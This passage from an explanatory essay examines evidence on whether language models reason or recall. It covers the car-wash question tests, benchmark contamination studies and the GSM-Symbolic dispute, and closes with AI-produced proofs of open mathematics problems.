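Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disc solution, and they wrote one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they had the procedure in some form. But they could have recalled the program, since programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades, and that weakens the result as evidence of generalization. Lawsen's test also measures a different ability from Apple's test. It refutes the claim that models don't know how to solve the puzzle, but not the claim that they can't carry out a thousand steps without slips, because the program carries out the steps.

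The same issue arises in a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Because the ordinary alphabet is very common in the training data, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) set similar problems in a shuffled alphabet, which they printed with the problem. If the shuffled alphabet began X L V A K, for example, XLV would change to XLK. The models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's fell much less, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

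Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the shuffled problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, but moving two places takes more than that. To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, and it then solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did.

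This change was fair if the question is whether GPT-4 can find an analogy. Code can look up a letter's position, but GPT-4 still had to work out that the last letter moves and by how much. Millière and Rathkopf accept that counting could explain the gap. They add that people have to keep track of positions too, but can easily look back at the printed alphabet. A narrower form of the original result still holds. Without code, GPT-4 was worse than people at applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar alphabet. This is evidence of weaker generalization, at least in a model from that period, and it affects anyone who uses the model without a code tool.

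### The repair-shop question, step by step

The Indian Express did not report how many times the engineer asked the chatbots about the repair shop 50 meters away, or with what settings. Several researchers have since tested almost the same question, usually with a car wash in place of the repair shop. Their results can provide most of the information needed to check whether the failure had other causes.

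**Is there a right answer?** Most people think so. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a survey in which 10,000 people chose between "drive" and "walk", and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Some of the others may have clicked carelessly, but it is still an overstatement to say that any human gets the question right.

A tester should repeat the question, because a model's answer can vary. Wunderlich, writing for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models the question once each, and 11 correctly said to drive. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. A tester should also read the models' reasons. Perplexity's Sonar said to drive the first time because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and it was wrong in all ten repeats.

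A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 26 percent, by the 95 percent bound used earlier. Wunderlich made the stronger claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later gave it under other conditions.

**Rewording the question** can show whether a failure came from an unlucky phrasing. Li and colleagues used six phrasings each for a car wash, a gas station and a tire shop. They tested seven open models by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, without a chain of thought. Six of the models preferred the right answer in only 9 of 108 cases, so an unlucky phrasing was not to blame. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18 prompts, though it had been right only once in Wunderlich's ten tries. The two tests used different distances, wordings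 and ways of collecting the answer, and it isn't clear which of these mattered. Someone who had seen only one of the tests would have got the wrong idea of the model.

**Running the test with thinking on and off.** In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the version without reasoning never was. But thinking does not reliably prevent the failure. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes two cases in which extended reasoning led to the wrong answer. In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks reports that Claude Opus 4.6 said to drive whether or not extended thinking was on.

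**Changing the instructions.** Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times and got the wrong answer, "walk", every time. When Jo added facts about the user, including that their car was parked in the driveway, the model gave six correct answers. Jo then left out those facts and told the model to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result before recommending anything, and it gave 17 correct answers. In all 17, the model described the task as getting the car there. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there.

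A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows that other instructions can easily undo this. With the same short instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 tries. Jo then placed them inside the much longer prompt of a commercial interview coach, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model was then right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

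| Who answered, and how | Source | "Drive" |
|---|---|---|
| People, choosing between two buttons | Wunderlich | 71.5% of 10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, question alone | Wunderlich | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | Wunderlich | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Wunderlich | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, question alone | Jo | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with facts about the user and car | Jo | 6 of 20 |
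| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to state the task first | Jo | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to state the task first | Jo | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same instructions in a long prompt | Jo | 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 |

These are small tests by one researcher. Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without the instructions, so the tests don't show how much the instructions helped the newer model.

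**A control question can help detect a default answer.** A model that answers "drive" by default would pass every test so far. Li and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. This errand doesn't require the car, so if a model still answers "drive", its earlier answers probably didn't depend on the need to bring the car. Jo did not run this kind of control.

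Li and colleagues built their 100 accepted scenarios in this paired form and gave them to ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in nearly every trial where the hidden requirement applied, but in 18 percent of trials it acted as if the requirement applied when it didn't, compared with about 10 percent for people. Li and colleagues also gave four models instructions to break the goal into steps, which resemble Jo's. The instructions reliably improved only one model, and only slightly. Jo's 17 out of 20 may therefore overstate how well the model had learned to notice requirements.

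**Interference** is another possible cause of a failure. Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for their seven open models. The preference for walking faded with distance, just as it did when the errand was a cup of coffee, so the need to bring the car did not settle the answer by itself. Mentioning the car wash lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. In six of the models, this was too little to change the answer until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Mechanistic interference might look like this from the outside, with a habit of recommending walking for short distances outweighing the correct consideration that the car has to be there. But Li and colleagues did not look inside the networks, and they say their results don't identify a mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest examples of interference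 come from small networks trained on a single kind of arithmetic, where memorized answers can spoil the output of a general procedure.

**It helps to test current models with new questions.** The car-wash question spread widely in February 2026, so later models may have seen the answer. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 still had trouble with less famous versions. When the errand was to have new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the models chose to drive only 46 percent of the time on average.

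Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models on 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as using a lighter 50 meters under water. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent. Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Some models mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44 percent of cases.

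When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts without the distracting request, the models usually answered correctly, so they conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". Whether they are right depends on which competence the question tests. The models do know that a car has to be at the repair shop. But the question never mentions that requirement, so a person who answers it well has noticed the requirement without help. A tester who asks how the car will get there has already pointed it out. Jo's follow-up question, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", brought Sonnet 4.5 to the right answer in 95 percent of its failures on the bare question, but that is very little evidence that it can notice such things on its own. The instruction to state the task first is a better test because it doesn't mention the car, and asking the gift-card question alongside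 it would improve the test further.

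## Testing whether a correct answer was recalled

A model that solves a problem may have worked out the answer or recalled it from training. Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, makes recall possible but doesn't prove that it happened, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. Testing for recall therefore requires asking both whether the problem was in the training data and whether the model would have failed if it hadn't been.

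### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training text for the question. Developers do this before training, usually by looking for shared strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 matching words, and its filter for GPT-4 for 50 matching characters. This method finds copies but misses reworded questions.

Outsiders can search the training data of only the few models whose developers publish it, such as Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1 percent of its pretraining text. They looked for exact copies of test questions and for *semantic duplicates*. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test question, but a model that learns to solve it can solve the test question too. To find these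 duplicates, they used a program that turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A language model then judged which of the closest matches to each test question posed the same task.

The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of a set of competition problems from Codeforces. When they ran the standard filters on these duplicates, no single filter removed more than about 6.5 percent of them.

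Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches. But the judging model also accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that people had marked as different, which could inflate the figures. With 100 candidates per problem, errors at that rate would give almost every problem at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, but 76 percent could still be too high.

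Finding a duplicate also doesn't show that it helped the model. To measure this, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half left out of the extra training. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions made almost no difference. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles didn't improve either, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those from the start.

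Stored answers can't explain the gain on the second half. The model had learned something that carried over to new questions of the same type, which is a narrow form of generalization. A contaminated benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability even when the strict memorization claim is false. Even when the researchers mixed duplicates into other training data at the rate they had estimated for real data, only about 4 in 10,000 items, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points.

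### Hiding part of the question

If the training data is secret, a tester can blank out part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that restores an arbitrary detail exactly was probably trained on the question.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried this on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In one version of the test they hid a wrong answer option, and in the other the longest word in the question. They counted a question as memorized if the model restored the word exactly or matched at least half the wording of the option. On average, this flagged 72.5 percent of the questions. Their web search had found only 13.8 percent of the same questions online with the answers.

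The 72.5 percent figure is too high to be a reliable measure of recall. The researchers compare how often the models restore a word with the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002 percent. But a reader who has never seen the sentence "Mitochondria produce most of the cell's ____" can fill in "energy". Restoring a wrong option word for word is better evidence of recall, and the models did this 14.2 percent of the time on average. Even so, a model might do this without having seen the question, for example by guessing that the option missing from 10, 20 and 40 is 30.

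DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorization. A fault in how they extracted its answers seems at least as likely, since the model got only 29 percent of the questions right in another of their experiments, barely better than guessing among four options. A tester could make this method much more convincing by also blanking out words in questions written after the models were trained, which would show how often a model can guess the missing text without having memorized it.

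The method can also miss contamination. A model that learned the answer from a reworded copy can't restore the original wording. Developers may also have trained a model not to reproduce long passages.

Developers can do more than outsiders, because they know what they trained on. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs for models to fix, and concluded that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests can increase the error from contamination, because if a test requires details missing from the problem description, a model that remembers the published fix has an advantage over one that writes a different but correct fix.

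### Comparing old and new problems

A model can't have memorized a problem that nobody had written when its training data was collected. Testers can therefore compare its scores on problems from before and after the training cutoff. In the best-known result of this kind, which Mitchell cites, GPT-4 did worse on programming problems from after its 2021 cutoff. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had stored some solutions or had at least been trained on very similar problems. The result is now dated, because newer models have later cutoffs and may have been trained on the problems that were new to GPT-4.

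The newer problems may be harder. A tester can check this on contest websites, which often publish the share of contestants who solved each problem. If contestants also did worse on the newer problems, contamination is not the only explanation for the model's lower scores. A new problem can also be a reworked version of an old one, which would hide contamination. And the announced cutoff may apply only to pretraining, in which case developers may have added newer material in later stages.

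### Writing similar problems

Researchers can test for recall by writing new problems that resemble an old benchmark. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems, 1,319 of which are for testing. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k. According to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), it copies the style and complexity of GSM8K to reveal models that had fitted the old test too closely. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models at the time did about as well as before. The old scores therefore overstated what some models could do, but contamination was not the main reason the best models scored so high.

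Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private so that it wouldn't leak into training data. Their comparison depends on its problems being as easy as those in GSM8K, but other researchers can't check this without access to them. The same doubt applies to MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar report that scores fell and the ranking of models changed, but a lower score alone doesn't show whether the new questions were less familiar to the models or just harder.

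### Altering known problems

An altered-problem test keeps most of a known problem and changes the names, numbers, wording or rules. Because the original and altered versions are a matched pair, the tester doesn't have to write a new benchmark of equal difficulty, but still has to make sure the change doesn't make the problem harder.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used very small changes, of the kind a person would ignore or not notice. They gradually made these changes larger and measured sensitivity, the biggest drop in performance from one step to the next. A model that had only stored the exact text should fail suddenly, while one that had learned the underlying pattern should get worse slowly.

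They tested eight open programming models on 19 benchmarks. One result suggests the method can detect memorization. StarCoder's training data included a benchmark called APPS, and the model's sensitivity on APPS reached 0.8, among the highest they recorded. Researchers had long suspected that Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, had also leaked into training data, but the models' sensitivity on it was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair. On CVEFixes, which was also suspected of having leaked, sensitivity was below 0.1.

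This suggests that the models' performance didn't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't show that either benchmark was absent from the training data. A model that retrieves answers by approximate match might still succeed after such small changes, so larger changes make a stronger test. Djiré and colleagues also warn that a model may fail on the changed input because it knows too little about the subject, so high sensitivity doesn't necessarily indicate recall.

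### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

In the best-known altered-problem test, from Apple, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with blanks and set conditions on what could fill them, so that the answer still made sense. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 variants. Then they tested 25 models, giving each model eight worked examples before every question.

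Most models did worse on the variants, and for 21 of the 25, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Adding one or two conditions to a problem lowered most scores further. The researchers suggested that the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and were imitating steps from their training data.

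The scores rule out the strict memorization claim for these problems, so the dispute is about what the drop in accuracy means. A model that had only stored the answers would give the original answer after the numbers in a question changed, and would get nearly every variant wrong. GPT-4o got 94.9 percent of the variants right, compared with 95 percent of the originals. Even phi-2, a small model with one of the largest drops, got about 40 percent of the variants right.

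Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100 questions and found that a model's scores on its best and worst sets could differ by 12 or 15 points. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reply in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance alone produces differences of this size. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

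Mirzadeh and colleagues answer in a later appendix that this is the wrong comparison. They argue that someone should solve either all or none of the versions of a problem that differ only in names, depending on whether they understand it. Arithmetic can't explain variation between these versions, because the numbers stay the same. But they assume that people would be almost perfectly consistent and did not test this. They also acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

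**Were the variants harder?** One problem in the original benchmark involves 62 toys, but Apple's template for it picks a total between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. Larger numbers give a model more chances to make a mistake. The reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts estimated how often two models would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the rate was 82.1 percent with Apple's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was less than 1 point.

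Apple's researchers had considered this objection and checked the calculations that one model, Gemma2-9b-it, wrote in its answers. The model got 98.9 percent of them right on the original benchmark and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and one mistake makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points. The researchers reported a drop of almost 8 points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only part of it.

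*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models to check whether the drop was real. The 5,000 variants are not independent, because a model that can't handle a problem about train timetables will probably fail all 50 versions of it. There are also only 100 originals, so a few lucky answers can change the score on them by several points.

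Their statistical model deals with this by giving each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = *b* + *u* + *v*

The log-odds is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. The number *b* is the model's general level, and *u* is how much easier or harder than average this template is for the model. Only the variants have the term *v*, so it measures how much harder they are than an original built on the same template. For phi-2, *v* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.23. If phi-2 had a 50 percent chance of solving an original, it would have about a 19 percent chance of solving one of its variants.

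To check whether *v* could be due to chance in the choice of problems, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated *v*, 2,000 times for each model. They counted the change as statistically significant if *v* kept the same sign in more than 97.5 percent of the usable results. Eight of the 20 models met this threshold. But about one in 20 such tests would be expected to pass by luck, and after a standard correction for this, only phi-2 still passed.

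A drop can be real without being statistically significant. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, but the drop was not significant because 100 originals are too few to measure a change of that size precisely. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The earlier reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts also found weak evidence of a drop across the models as a group, though only three of the 25 did significantly worse individually.

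Another reason to prefer the new scores is that five pairs of related models in Apple's published table have exactly the same average and spread on the variants, which is very unlikely unless someone copied a row by mistake. Two of the affected models, Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, have quite different scores in the new run.

| Model | Originals → variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues | Originals → variants, Długosz and colleagues | With an irrelevant sentence, Mirzadeh and colleagues |
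|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 53.0 → 41.4 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 → 25.6 | 48.0 → 47.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0 → 74.6 | 55.0 → 47.4 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 → 82.1 | 87.0 → 79.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 → 94.9 | not tested | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 → 92.7 | not tested | 77.4 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers.

To examine what caused the drop, Długosz and colleagues first confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers overall. They then scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, and included this score in the statistical model. For four of the eight language models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant.

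They also gave the eight models worked examples in four other formats. Two used ordinary language, one of them with headings for what the problem gives and what it asks. The other two asked for a short program, which a computer then ran. Five models had no significant drop in any of these formats. Phi-2 still had a significant drop with both ordinary-language formats, but with the simple program format it did slightly better on the variants than on the originals. Apparently, it could set up the new problems correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

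For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. This may be too harsh on Gemma-2-9b. Adding the headings raised its score on the variants from 61 to 71 percent, but its score on the originals only from 69 to 72 percent, so it could evidently solve many of the variants it had missed. Llama-3-8B's drop was no longer significant with the ordinary-language formats, but its score on the originals fell from 55 percent to 21 and 16 percent, partly because it often gave no answer. Since it now failed most of the originals too, the lack of a significant drop doesn't show that it understands the problems.

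The rerun supports a much narrower conclusion than the original paper's. It found that small open models from 2024 did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, for reasons that differed from model to model. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and didn't include the four OpenAI models or any newer systems. They also left out the versions with extra conditions and the test that had produced Apple's largest drops.

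### The kiwi problem

In that test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that sounds relevant but shouldn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the undersized kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted those five and answered 185.

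Every model did much worse on problems like this one. Phi-3-mini fell from 85 percent on the originals to 18 percent, and o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, fell from 96 to 77 percent. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence generally didn't restore its score. The statistical objections don't explain these drops, because the reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 models did significantly worse.

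The drop shows that the extra sentence changed the answers, but not why. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many problems in which such a detail required subtraction, and copied that step. A person might also subtract the small kiwis, reasonably assuming that the detail matters because most numbers in school problems are meant to be used.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this second explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its problems with added irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, the models' scores dropped by about as much as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added sentence was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected sentence said that a product had cost €12 last month, which might leave a reader unsure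 which price to use. An approved one mentioned a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On the 117 approved problems, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no loss.

The GPT-4o result is especially informative because the post used the version that was current when Apple's paper appeared. Better training can't explain why that version did well, so the difference must come from the questions. This is good evidence that unclear wording caused much of the drop, at least for stronger models.

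This result isn't conclusive. The problems that a language model classifies as clear may be the ones that language models solve easily. A second model accepted about 36 percent of the same sentences, compared with 12 percent for the first, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is far from sharp. The drop was still negligible with the second model's selection, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

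Some of the original failures are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at listed prices that were 10 percent lower last year, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. The correct answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 percent off every price and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. Neither study reports how people did on these questions, so we don't know how often a person would make the same mistake.

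### Changing the rules

Changing the numbers in a problem does not change the method of solving it. A harder test changes the rules so that the familiar method gives a wrong answer, as in base-eight addition. The analogies in a shuffled alphabet work in much the same way.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues applied this idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on a range of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic, under both ordinary and unusual rules. The models usually did worse under the unusual rules, but often better than chance. A lookup table for the ordinary versions would have failed almost completely under the unusual rules, while a system with fully general rules would have shown little or no drop.

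We would expect a partial drop in score from a system that uses both recall and rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can recall the answers to 60 percent of the questions in a test. It also has a rule that solves 75 percent of such questions, whether or not it has seen them. On the original test, it gets 60 percent from memory and three-quarters of the other 40 percent from the rule, for a total of 90 percent. If an alteration makes recall useless but leaves the rule intact, the model's score falls to 75 percent.

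The 15-point drop measures only the questions that the model could answer from memory but not with its rule. It therefore understates how much the model had memorized, which was 60 percent of the answers. But the 60 percent doesn't mean that most of the model's ability was memorization, because the rule alone could solve three-quarters of the test.

The same 15-point drop could also come from a system with no stored answers, if its method works less well on the altered problems. This is a serious possibility when the rules of the problem change, as in a switch from base ten to base eight, because the model has practiced base ten far more. People are also slower and make more mistakes in base eight, but we don't conclude from this that they memorized their sums in base ten.

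The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. If a model answers 83 to 47 + 36 in base eight, it has given the base-ten sum, which it may have recalled or calculated. A tester can find out which by trying numbers so long that nobody is likely to have published their sum. A model that still gives the exact base-ten answer must be calculating, but with the wrong rule. A model that answers 95 or 104 to the short sum has probably tried to use the new rule and made a slip. For a problem with altered numbers, the mistake that most strongly suggests recall is the correct answer to the original problem.

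## Success on problems with no published answer

A tester who alters a published problem can't be sure how closely the new version resembles something in the training data. This doubt is much smaller if nobody had solved the problem before developers trained the model, because no training text contained the solution. If the model solves it and someone confirms that the solution is correct, the strict memorization claim fails for that answer. Luck could still explain a correct answer that is a single number, but hardly a proof several pages long in which every step has to follow.

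The retrieval claim is harder to refute with such successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many solutions to open problems arrange existing ideas in a new way, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. (Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who catalogs unsolved problems.) A few successes also don't refute the claim that models generalize weakly.

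### Contest and benchmark problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year. The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the 2025 problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former olympiad winners graded them independently. OpenAI ran the test itself, and critics complained that the company disclosed little about the model and its training data. Members of the OpenAI team told Scientific American that they had let the model work on problems for hours.

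These results contradict the strict claim unless the problems had leaked or were close copies of older ones. They are weaker evidence against the retrieval claim, because olympiad problems have to be solvable by well-prepared teenagers in an hour or two, and past contests supply many worked examples.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with unpublished answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved it. Between those dates, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro.

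The scores of 5 and 97.6 percent come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and a correction in June 2026 left 43. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that all scores rose after the correction, which suggests that the old version marked some correct answers wrong. The 5 percent score may therefore understate what models could do in 2025.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Astra's score of 97.6 percent on the corrected set means it got about one answer wrong. If Epoch still withheld a similar share of that set, Astra must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too, and OpenAI's access can't explain that.

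### What was new in the unit distance proof

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbors one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by picking a longer distance that joins each point to more than four others, then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, a point 4 steps across and 7 up is √65 away, because 16 + 49 = 65, and so is a point 8 across and 1 up. There are 16 such points in all directions, so a large grid has about 8*n* pairs.

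Complex numbers show where these matches come from. Write the point 4 across and 7 up as 4 + 7*i*, where *i*² = −1. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes split into a pair of factors: 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at the right distance:

(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*
(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

Another prime of this kind doubles the number of choices but also lengthens the distance, which requires a bigger grid. The number of pairs per point therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

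OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and gave a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The model replaced the numbers *a* + *bi* with a sequence of number systems whose elements have more and more coordinates. In these systems, an ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors instead of one. With a fixed set of primes, each added coordinate multiplies the number of choices and the number of points, each by a constant factor, so the number of pairs per point grows like a fixed power of *n*. To get back to the plane, the proof keeps one complex coordinate of each element.

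The resulting arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. This gives at least *n*^0.014 unit distances per point. That is only about 25 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰, but for large enough *n* it is more than the square grid gives.

Much of this proof was already known in separate pieces. Mathematicians had counted elements of this kind within a single number system. They also knew how to build an endless sequence of systems that don't spread their elements too thinly, and had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. According to Alon and colleagues, one new ingredient is letting the number system grow without limit.

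Bloom says people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to work seriously on disproving something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. He credits the model with great patience and a wide knowledge of techniques. He also says the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. One hint for the new proof would be "Look for a counterexample", which is surprising because most experts believed the conjecture. He guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and that a celebrated human proof on a related Erdős problem would have needed quite a bit more. He would still have recommended the new proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

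The whole proof had no near match, and the model had to make borrowed methods work under conditions that their earlier uses didn't involve. A supporter of the retrieval claim can fairly call this a recombination of known methods, but it required rules that hold beyond the original examples, which models wouldn't have if the retrieval claim were true. The proof fits better with the narrower view that current models are stronger at combining known ideas than at inventing new ones.

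### Proofs that a computer has checked

Experts can overlook an error in a long proof, but Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions another version, 1.2 million lines long, that derives a deep earlier result from first principles.

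For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The checking program rejected proofs that had missing steps or proved a slightly different statement. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022.

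GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures.

One of the five proofs is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges must contain every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

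Astra's proof takes every ordering of the *n* points and counts the points joined to the first one in each. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings. The proof then shows by induction that the total can't exceed (*k* − 2)*n*! if the graph doesn't contain the tree. Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

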